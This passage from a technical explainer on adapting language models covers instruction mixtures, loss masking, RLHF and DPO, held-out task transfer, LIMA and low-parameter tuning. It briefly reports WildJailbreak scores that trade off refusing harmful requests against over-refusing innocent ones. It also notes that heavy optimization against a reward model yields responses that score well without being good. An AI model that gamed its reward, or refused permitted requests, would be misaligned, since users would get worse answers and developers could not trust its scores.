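| + precise instructions | 74.1 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 24.7 | 14.6 |
| + mathematics | 54.0 | 5.4 | 14.2 | 23.9 | 18.3 |
| + safety | 56.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 14.0 |

Each data source mainly raised the score closest to its subject, and several lowered other scores. FLAN's rewritten datasets helped with reasoning questions but not chat, while prompts from real users more than tripled the chat score. Oddly, adding precise instructions raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 30.1 to 42.2, while adding mathematics data raised it to only 39.7. Part of the GSM8K score may depend on giving the answer in the expected form.

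### Olmo 3's instruction mixture

The final mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat, has 2,152,112 prompts with responses.

| Type of example | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and reasoning with checkable answers | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Chat and precise instructions | 446,371 | 20.7% |
| Programming | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Use of tools such as web search | 227,579 | 10.6% |
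| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Languages other than English (Aya) | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| FLAN | 89,981 | 4.2% |
| Tables and fixed answers | 5,069 | 0.2% |

Only about a fifth of this is chat or practice in following instructions precisely. OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, supplies 7,132 prompts, a third of one percent of the total. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in the chat data with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. In about 200,000 of the tool-use examples, a model wrote the user's request, the assistant's messages and the simulated tool output.

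Tuning the 7-billion-weight model on this mixture used 3.4 billion tokens, about one for every 1,700 of the 5.9 trillion used in pretraining. That ratio understates the adaptation, because Olmo 3 Instruct started from an intermediate version of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model, rather than from the base model. That version had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on 45.4 billion tokens. Together, the two rounds used about 0.8% as many tokens as pretraining, or fourteen times as many as the instruction mixture alone.

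In a test at 7 billion weights, starting from the reasoning model raised the average score over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The tuned model still gave short answers, without the long reasoning it had learned to write in the previous round.

### What happens when the prompt counts too

Masking the prompt is conventional but not obviously the best choice. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, compared it with counting prompt and response equally in the loss on seven instruction datasets. Counting the prompt helped most when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. On LIMA, it led to a higher loss on the training responses but a lower loss on responses from a different dataset, which suggests that it reduced overfitting. That seems plausible, since a model can easily memorise a few short answers, and the prompts give it more text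 to learn from.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tried intermediate settings. They gave prompt tokens a weight $\lambda_p$ and response tokens a weight $\lambda_r$:

$$L = -\frac{\lambda_p \sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda_r \sum_{t \in \text{response}} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\text{number of tokens with non-zero weight}}$$

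The usual masked loss gives prompt tokens a weight of $\lambda_p = 0$ and response tokens a weight of $\lambda_r = 1$. Chatterjee and colleagues varied both weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2, using five models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, which produced 525 tuned models. They compared the settings by average score across five benchmarks. The masked loss was not the best setting for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset, and setting both weights to 1 was best for one pair. The best setting for each pair beat the masked loss by 6.55% on average.

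A developer should expect a gain of less than 6.55%. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings for each pair on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, so some of the gain is luck. The gains were also uneven: six pairs gained between 10% and about 20%, and the other nine gained less than 5%. For Mistral-7B on one dataset, the best prompt weight was zero. In that case, lowering the response weight doesn't change the balance between prompt and response. It only scales down the whole loss, much like lowering the learning rate. After preference training, the settings that had been best before it kept an advantage of 2.44%, which is probably a better guide to what a developer would gain.

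It is also unclear when training should give the prompt more weight. Shi found that doing so helped when responses were short relative to prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues found the opposite tendency, but they compared only three datasets, so the correlation is very weak evidence.

The strangest result was that models trained to predict only the prompts, not the responses, still improved over their base models. With the largest dataset, they improved on four of the five benchmarks, all except AlpacaEval. With the smaller datasets, they improved mainly on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. So part of the benefit of instruction tuning seems to come from training on the requests, even without learning to imitate the answers.

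### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good responses but doesn't directly compare better and worse ones. Preference training adds this comparison. People or another model choose between two responses to a prompt $x$, and each training example contains the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model $r$ to give the preferred response a higher score. Lambert writes the probability that it assigns to the observed preference as

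$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score difference of 2 means a predicted preference of 88%. RL then raises the expected score of the language model's own responses, while a penalty holds the model near its starting point:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

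Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities differ. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model optimized too strongly for the reward model's score will produce responses that score well without being good.

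Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It trains on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

which falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, each compared with the starting model. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues used about 260,000 such pairs. Many took the preferred response from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Their first attempt at a separate set, in which GPT-4.1 ranked responses from mostly strong models, was no better than their old data. Deliberately including weak models and rejecting the worst response did help, apparently because the model learns from the contrast within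 each pair.

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 Instruct's last stage mixed such tasks with general chat, for which another model scored the responses. The 7-billion-weight version changed as follows:

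| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

Most of the improvement in instruction following came from supervised fine-tuning. The chat score doubled with preference training. Mathematics improved a great deal in both later stages, though researchers dispute whether RL gives a model new abilities. General knowledge hardly changed.

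### The InstructGPT experiment

The InstructGPT experiment made this sequence standard. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights. Contractors supplied the answers for supervised fine-tuning and the rankings for the reward model that guided RL. To test the result, contractors compared different models' outputs on requests from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

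Human raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion weights, they preferred its answers about 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions narrowed the gap, but raters still preferred InstructGPT in about 71% of comparisons.

This is strong evidence that GPT-3's default behaviour was badly suited to what customers wanted. It does not show that the small model knew more or could solve harder problems, since people would prefer a plain answer to an easy request over a list of further requests, however much the model that wrote the list knew. The test also favoured InstructGPT somewhat because the test requests resembled its training prompts, although contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences. The preferred models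 had gone through all three steps, so the result cannot be credited to instruction tuning alone.

### How a tuned model behaves differently

Most obviously, an instruction-tuned model answers a request instead of continuing the text, even when the request is a bare phrase such as "alligator and crocodile".

Instruction tuning also teaches the model to stop when it has finished its response. According to RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model generates text until it produces an end-of-sequence token or runs out of room in its context window. In ordinary text, that token marks the end of a document, which may be pages after the answer. Instruction data puts a closing marker after every response and includes it in the loss, so the model is trained to predict it there.

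The model also follows formats more reliably, including those that other software has to read. Ettinger and colleagues found that using one consistent format for all tool calls in the training data was crucial for stable tool use. Preference training tends to make a model wordy, because the people and models that judge responses often favour longer ones. For the chat part of Olmo 3's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the model did better after RL.

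Developers also teach models to decline some requests by training them on examples that pair harmful questions with refusals. Olmo 3's data also includes harmless requests that the model can't fulfill. In these examples, the user asks for something similar to what the model's tools can do, but none of them can do it, and the assistant explains why it can't help.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests without also refusing innocent ones is hard. The WildJailbreak test mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that look similar. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct resisted 80.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 88.1% of the innocent ones. After preference training and RL, it complied with 98.0% of the innocent requests but resisted only 69.1% of the harmful ones.

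## Whether a tuned model handles tasks it was not tuned on

People ask instruction-tuned models to do many tasks that the tuning data doesn't include. Researchers estimate how well a model will handle such requests by testing it on held-out tasks.

### Holding out whole families of tasks

Wei and colleagues held out whole types of task so that tuning on similar datasets would not inflate FLAN's scores. They grouped 62 datasets into twelve clusters by task type and, for each cluster they tested, tuned a separate model on data from the others.

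Clusters can still overlap. Judging whether two sentences are paraphrases is similar to judging whether one entails the other, so Wei and colleagues also removed the paraphrase datasets from the tuning data when they tested entailment. They acknowledged that the clustering is partly subjective.

Tasks that look different may also use the same text. Researchers can turn one set of reading passages into separate tasks of answering questions, writing questions and spotting wrong answers. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) therefore dropped every training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task.

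Neither precaution prevents a model from seeing held-out tasks during pretraining. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the paper on T0, notes that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, as a labelled question-answering dataset does. The FLAN and T0 papers both report checks for such overlap, which found no sign that it had distorted the results. The problem is worse for recent models like Olmo 3, whose base versions may have been trained on a "held-out" task family during midtraining.

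### FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights. Wei and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Some templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. The tuned model beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts use the template that did best on labelled development examples for each dataset, so a user without such examples should expect somewhat worse results.

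The gains were large for entailment, reading comprehension and factual questions. FLAN beat its base model on only three of the seven tasks that involved common sense or working out what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues had phrased all seven as unfinished sentences, which a base model can complete without instruction.

T0 is a smaller model, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, tuned with four families of tasks held out at once: entailment, pronoun reference, word senses and choosing how a passage continues. It equalled or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. The reported scores are medians over all the prompts, not results from the best one. On HellaSwag, one of the two datasets where GPT-3 stayed ahead, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when the instructions were removed from the prompt, which is consistent with FLAN's weaker results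 on unfinished sentences.

Super-NaturalInstructions is much broader, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Its task definitions average 57 words, whereas FLAN's instructions were typically one sentence. Wang and colleagues made Tk-Instruct by tuning an 11-billion-weight T5 on 757 English tasks. Each prompt contained the task's definition and two worked examples. They scored the outputs out of 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer.

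| Method | 119 unseen English tasks | 35 unseen tasks in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a worked example | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5, not instruction-tuned | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| T0 | 32.3 | – |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 | – |
| mTk-Instruct (tuned on many languages) | 57.1 | 66.1 |
| Models tuned on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 | 94.0 |

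In English, tuning on other tasks closed about 70% of the gap between T5's untuned score and its score after direct training on the test tasks. T0 was hardly better than untuned T5 here, although it had done well on its own held-out tasks. Wang and colleagues suspected that their prompts were too different from the ones T0 was trained on.

### More tasks and larger models

All of these projects found that tuning a model on more tasks improved its performance on unseen ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled, but adding examples of each task stopped helping after about 64 per task. A smaller model tuned on more tasks could also nearly match a larger one. A T5 with 770 million weights scored 48.0 after tuning on 757 tasks, and one with 3 billion weights scored 48.4 after tuning on 128.

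In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) extended the curve using Flan 2022, a Google collection of 1,836 tasks that merges the earlier collections and adds dialogue, programming and worked reasoning. They tuned T5 models of five sizes on random subsets of these tasks, starting from 8. They kept MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, out of the tuning data. MMLU scores kept rising with the number of tuning tasks for every model except the smallest. Scores on tasks in the tuning data peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, though larger models peaked later and declined less.

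Still, the number of tuning tasks alone is a poor predictor of how well a model handles new ones. When Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-weight T5 on different collections, it scored 41.4 on zero-shot MMLU with the 62 datasets of the original FLAN, but only 35.6 with the roughly 1,600 tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. The full Flan 2022 collection raised the score to 50.3, but without its reversed tasks the score was 41.7. MMLU is also less strictly held out than FLAN's test clusters were, because the Flan 2022 data contain plenty of other question answering.

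The effect of model size is more contested. Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with models from 422 million to 137 billion weights. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks in the two largest models, at 68 and 137 billion weights, but worsened it in models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity.

FLAN's result has not held up as a general rule. T0 showed gains at 3 billion weights, and in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) saw a T5 with 770 million weights go from 22 to 46 ROUGE-L on unseen tasks. The T0 paper offers two possible reasons for the disagreement. T5 was first trained to fill in missing passages, which may be better preparation than the left-to-right prediction used to train LaMDA-PT. T0's prompts were also more varied than FLAN's, including one in which a Quora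 administrator asks whether to merge two questions. The experiments described here do not separate these factors, but FLAN's result seems specific to one model family and one set of templates, rather than evidence of a minimum size for transfer.

### What the gains might consist of

A tuned model may score higher on an unseen task because it has learned to follow instructions, or only because it has learned to answer in the expected form, such as "yes" or "no" instead of the rambling text a base model would produce. The unseen task may also resemble the tuning tasks more than its name suggests, and the MMLU scores are some evidence of this.

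Wei and colleagues tested whether instructions mattered by tuning two more models without them. They tuned one on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and the other on inputs preceded by the names of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out clusters. The comparison is a little unfair to the first model, because its test prompts contained instructions and its training data did not. But the second model also did worse than FLAN when its test prompts contained dataset names, as in its training.

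Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison using a 3-billion-weight T5, giving it only a task definition at test time. The model scored 45.0 after training with definitions, 33.3 after training with short task names and 22.4 after training with two worked examples and no definition. So training with definitions makes definitions more useful to the model, though it may still pick up a few words from each one and ignore the rest.

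### Misleading, simplified and scrambled instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompt templates for entailment. Some contained the right question, and others contained a related but wrong one (can the first sentence be paraphrased as the second?), an absurd one (is this sports news?) or an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. A model that answered the wrong question should do badly. For example, in a sample of 30 pairs that one of the two researchers labelled by hand, 17 were entailments and only one was a paraphrase.

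Without any examples, T0 did about as well with the paraphrase question as with the correct one, at both 3 billion and 11 billion weights. Given a few training examples, every model tested, including GPT-3, learned just as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Only T0++, a variant tuned on more datasets, distinguished between all the categories of template in the zero-shot test, but it still scored suspiciously well with the absurd ones.

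Kung and Peng altered the instructions during tuning as well. They reduced each task definition to the list of allowed labels, or to nothing if the task had no fixed labels. The resulting models did almost as well on unseen tasks as models tuned with the full definitions. Worked examples with wrong answers did no harm, as long as the tuning data had at most 50 items per task.

They then compared the tuned model with random guessing among the allowed labels. Tuning on a single training item per task raised the share of answers that were valid labels from 27% to 97%, and exact matches on classification tasks from 12.8% to 43%. Random guessing got 42.6% exact matches, so nearly all of the gain in this setting came from learning to give a valid label.

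I think this result is right about small models with little tuning data and easy to over-read otherwise.

With 200 items per task, the same model reached 52%, about 9 points above guessing. The prompts in the definition experiments also contained two worked examples. A model can often infer the task from these, so shortening the definition lowered the score less than it would have without the examples. In Wang and colleagues' larger model, adding the definition to two worked examples still raised the score from 49.3 to 54.3.

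T0's own results don't fit the format explanation well either. Its developers took the allowed answer with the highest probability as the model's answer, so untuned T5 could not lose points for invalid answers, though it might still have favoured one label regardless of the input. T0 beat it on every held-out dataset. Kung and Peng themselves found that T0 gave a valid label only 65% of the time on Super-NaturalInstructions. When they restricted it to valid labels, its classification score rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, so invalid labels probably explain much of its poor performance on that benchmark.

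Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, worked out which parts of a definition matter. They labelled the content of every definition in the English part of Super-NaturalInstructions, removed one type of content at a time and retrained three models. All prompts kept two worked examples. The ROUGE-L scores on unseen tasks were:

| Definition in the prompt | BART-Large (400 million weights) | T5-Large (770 million) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
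|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Full, without label information | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Full, words in random order | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Only task category, domain, reasoning type and labels | 40.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 |
| Full | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |

Most of the benefit of a definition comes from its label information, as Kung and Peng's results would suggest. But larger models gain more from a full definition over none (1.5, 4.0 and 9.4 points, from smallest to largest) and lose more when its words are scrambled (0.4, 2.3 and 5.1 points). Kung and Peng ran most of their experiments on a model at the lower end of this size range and none on a model above 7 billion weights. Their later test of Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight model tuned on varied requests, also suggests that the model uses some of the definitions' meaning. Shortening the definitions cut its score on generative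 tasks from 44.4 to 34.8.

The ability to follow instructions may come partly from pretraining. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on about a thousand responses with the instructions deleted, so the tuning could not teach the model which response belongs to which request. Another model judged its answers better than those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the base model's answers. Tuning on only poems or only school mathematics also produced fairly general instruction following, but tuning on chess games did not.

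Hewitt and colleagues then measured how often models gave the response written for an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%. The base model could apparently already match requests with answers, but gave every good answer too little probability to produce it. Llama-2's pretraining data are not public and may have included instructions, but OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, gave similar results.

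### Instructions that contradict the usual task

A model can pass most held-out tests by guessing what people normally want. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) ruled this out by swapping the labels, so that a model had to call a positive review "negative". Larger tuned models were better at following ordinary and neutral labels, but with swapped labels even GPT-4 did little better than chance.

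*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) reports a similar test on tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights. The models were told to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or give twice the correct number. Among the questions a model answers correctly under normal instructions, the failure rate is the share for which it still gives the correct answer when told not to.

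On reading questions for middle-school students, the failure rate was 95.7% for the smallest model and 4.2% for the largest. On a set of science questions, it fell from 79.8% to 0.5%. A model that chose among the four options at random would fail 25% of the time, so the small models were strongly drawn to the usual answer. On one arithmetic dataset, however, the 27-billion-weight model failed more often than the 9-billion-weight one. All of these models had been tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tuning from that of stronger base models. Still, the results make it hard to argue that larger tuned models merely recognise the format of a task.

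### Transfer to other languages

Developers tune models mostly on English, as in Olmo 3's instruction mixture. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which were very rare in its tuning data, though it often replied in English.

Scores on Super-NaturalInstructions give a rough estimate of how much the effect of tuning carries over to new tasks. InstructGPT scored 7.1 points more than GPT-3 on the English tasks but only 1.5 points more on the tasks in other languages, where it barely beat a baseline that copies an answer from the prompt. The two sets contain different tasks, so language alone doesn't explain the gap. mTk-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues tuned on 1,271 tasks in many languages, scored 13.3 points more than InstructGPT on the non-English tasks. This shows that tuning can transfer to new tasks in other languages, but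 not that tuning in English alone is enough. The two models also differ in their base model and in their prior exposure to the prompt format.

Wei and colleagues held all translation data out of FLAN's tuning, and it still beat zero-shot GPT-3 in all six translation directions they tested. It was good at translating into English but weaker at translating from English. They found this unsurprising, since about 90% of the pretraining text was English and the tokenizer was designed for English.

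### From one skill to another: supervised tuning and RL

Since 2025, most of this research has concerned reasoning models, and the question has become whether reinforcement learning (RL) transfers better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a task of navigating real streets. It trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another, such as different values for the picture cards. The gains from RL carried over to the new rules and to changes in the images, while the SFT models appeared to have memorised the old rules. RL still needed SFT first to stabilise the model's output format.

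*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) looked at transfer from mathematics to science questions, programming, planning, conversation and instruction following, which are much larger steps than a new rule in the same game. It covered more than 20 open-weight reasoning models with strong mathematics scores and introduced a Transferability Index to measure how far their gains extended to other domains. Some models improved in other domains and others did not. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) summarises the 2025 paper's findings on mathematics as similar to the pattern in the card game, with RL transferring better than SFT.

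That 2026 paper also questions the conditions behind both results. The card-game study did not train its SFT models on long worked reasoning, and the mathematics study trained for relatively few passes through the data. Many other comparisons start from instruction-tuned models and measure how much those models forget. A model can keep its old skills without gaining new ones, so these comparisons don't show which method transfers better.

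*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the failure to prompts that never changed during training. If every example states the same rules in the same words, a model can ignore the rules and still get every answer right. Varying the prompts removed this shortcut, and the SFT models could then handle new versions of the instructions. Similarly, the T0 developers found in 2021 that using several prompts per dataset instead of one raised the median score on most held-out datasets. Adding worked reasoning helped with harder problems, such as larger grids in the box-pushing game Sokoban or five cards instead of four. With both changes, SFT equalled or beat RL on these tests. However, the tests use variants of the same puzzles, so they provide little evidence about transfer from mathematics to conversation.

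RL also uses more data than SFT, since it trains on many attempts at each problem and SFT often has only one or two solutions. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the amounts for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. SFT generalised much better when given as many correct attempts as RL had used, and as well as RL when given the same total number of attempts, successful or not. It outperformed RL when they also mixed the sources of the solutions instead of taking them all from a larger model. So at least part of RL's advantage in the 2025 comparisons seems to have come from the quantity and variety of its training data, which developers can also give to SFT.

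## How much information adaptation adds

Olmo 3's instruction mixture has about two million examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000, with no preference training or reinforcement learning, and produced an assistant whose answers people often liked as much as those of commercial products. They took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for adaptation, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, tuning mainly selects one of the many kinds of writer that a base model can already imitate. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

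### The LIMA experiment

LIMA is a tuned version of LLaMA, Meta's base model with 65 billion weights. Of its 1,000 examples, 400 were highly rated answers from Stack Exchange forums, 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 came from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions. Zhou and colleagues wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The set had about 750,000 tokens, roughly 1/4,500 of the number in Olmo 3's instruction round.

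Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants, using the versions available in April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca, a dataset 52 times as large as LIMA's. In further tests on a smaller model, training on better responses and more varied prompts improved results, while adding more examples of the same kind helped little.

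The crowd workers only had to say which of two answers they preferred. Many of the prompts, such as requests to plan a trip, had no single correct answer, so the ratings mostly measure whether an answer looks helpful. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that preference ratings can hide large differences in accuracy. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, comparing the two copies' answers under the instructions from the LIMA experiment, preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy in 0.24%.

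The judge was GPT-4o rather than a crowd worker, but Zhou and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers nearly as often as the workers agreed with one another. GPT-4o also preferred the more accurate model on questions that require combining several facts, so it was not always misled. Still, the 43% figure is evidence about the style and general usefulness of LIMA's answers, and only weak evidence about whether LIMA could solve hard problems.

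### Tuning with few parameters

A thousand examples can still change all 65 billion weights. Other researchers have therefore limited how much of the network tuning may change.

Most of a Transformer's weights are in matrices, large tables of numbers that convert one list of numbers into another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed and trained only a correction to it:

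$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where the rank $r$ is a small number chosen by the developer. The product $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W_0$, but it depends on only $r(d+k)$ trained parameters instead of $dk$. In GPT-3, $d$ and $k$ can both be 12,288, so a matrix has about 151 million weights, while a correction of rank 4 has 98,304 parameters. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when tuning begins. After tuning, developers can add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the tuned model then runs as fast as the base model.

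Hu and colleagues corrected two types of matrix in this way, which reduced the storage needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Quality hardly suffered. DeBERTa XXL, a relative of BERT with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 91.3 on GLUE with 4.7 million trained parameters, compared with 91.1 after full fine-tuning.

LoRA grew out of an earlier and more extreme experiment. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only a short list $z$ of $d$ numbers, and used a fixed random projection $P$ to turn the list into changes to all $D$ weights:

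$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z), \qquad z \in \mathbb{R}^d, \quad d \ll D$$

Each number in $z$ shifts weights across the network in a random pattern. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, another relative of BERT, has 355 million weights, but the intrinsic dimension was only about 207 for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and 774 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

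The 90% mark is lenient. If full tuning scores 85% on a yes-or-no task with evenly split answers, the mark is 76.5%, only about three-quarters of the way from guessing to the full-tuning score. But the trends in intrinsic dimension are informative. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks along the way. It kept falling, although the model never saw those tasks during pretraining. Larger published models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions than smaller ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpreted intrinsic dimension as the length of a description of the task for someone who already has the pretrained model. For the paraphrase task, that description takes less than a kilobyte.

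Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, combined this idea with reinforcement learning (RL). Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a matrix $W$ as follows:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\Bigr)V^{\top}$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions in which $W$ already acts, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. Training 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

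Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised tuning needs more capacity than reinforcement learning (RL) because the model has to fit every word of the example solutions, relevant or not. In RL, the only useful signal is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit. Their RL run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem in each of three passes, so by this argument it supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

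The jump from 76% to 91% on GSM8K probably overstates the effect of the 13 parameters. Another team had measured the model's starting score at 88.2%, and Morris and colleagues used that team's starting scores in their second set of experiments. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from how the first experiment posed the questions or read the answers. The second set provides better evidence: across six mathematics tests, 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the improvement from full tuning, which reached 55.2.

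The starting model had also already gone through instruction tuning, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85%. All the tests were in mathematics. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters had a similar but weaker effect, recovering up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

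Some adaptation needs no change to the weights. URIAL, a prompt from Lin and colleagues that contains a short explanation and a few worked examples, gets base models to answer much like tuned assistants. *Represented but misread* (2026) also cites comparisons of the internal activity of base and tuned models as support for the hypothesis.

### Where small changes fall short

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the prediction that a few examples are enough. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that combine several facts. The score $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

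$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ differs between models and tasks. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew.

A small dataset is therefore enough to teach the form of an answer but not to get the best accuracy. It is less clear that the additional examples taught the models to reason, since they may instead have made an existing ability more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply their reasoning more effectively.

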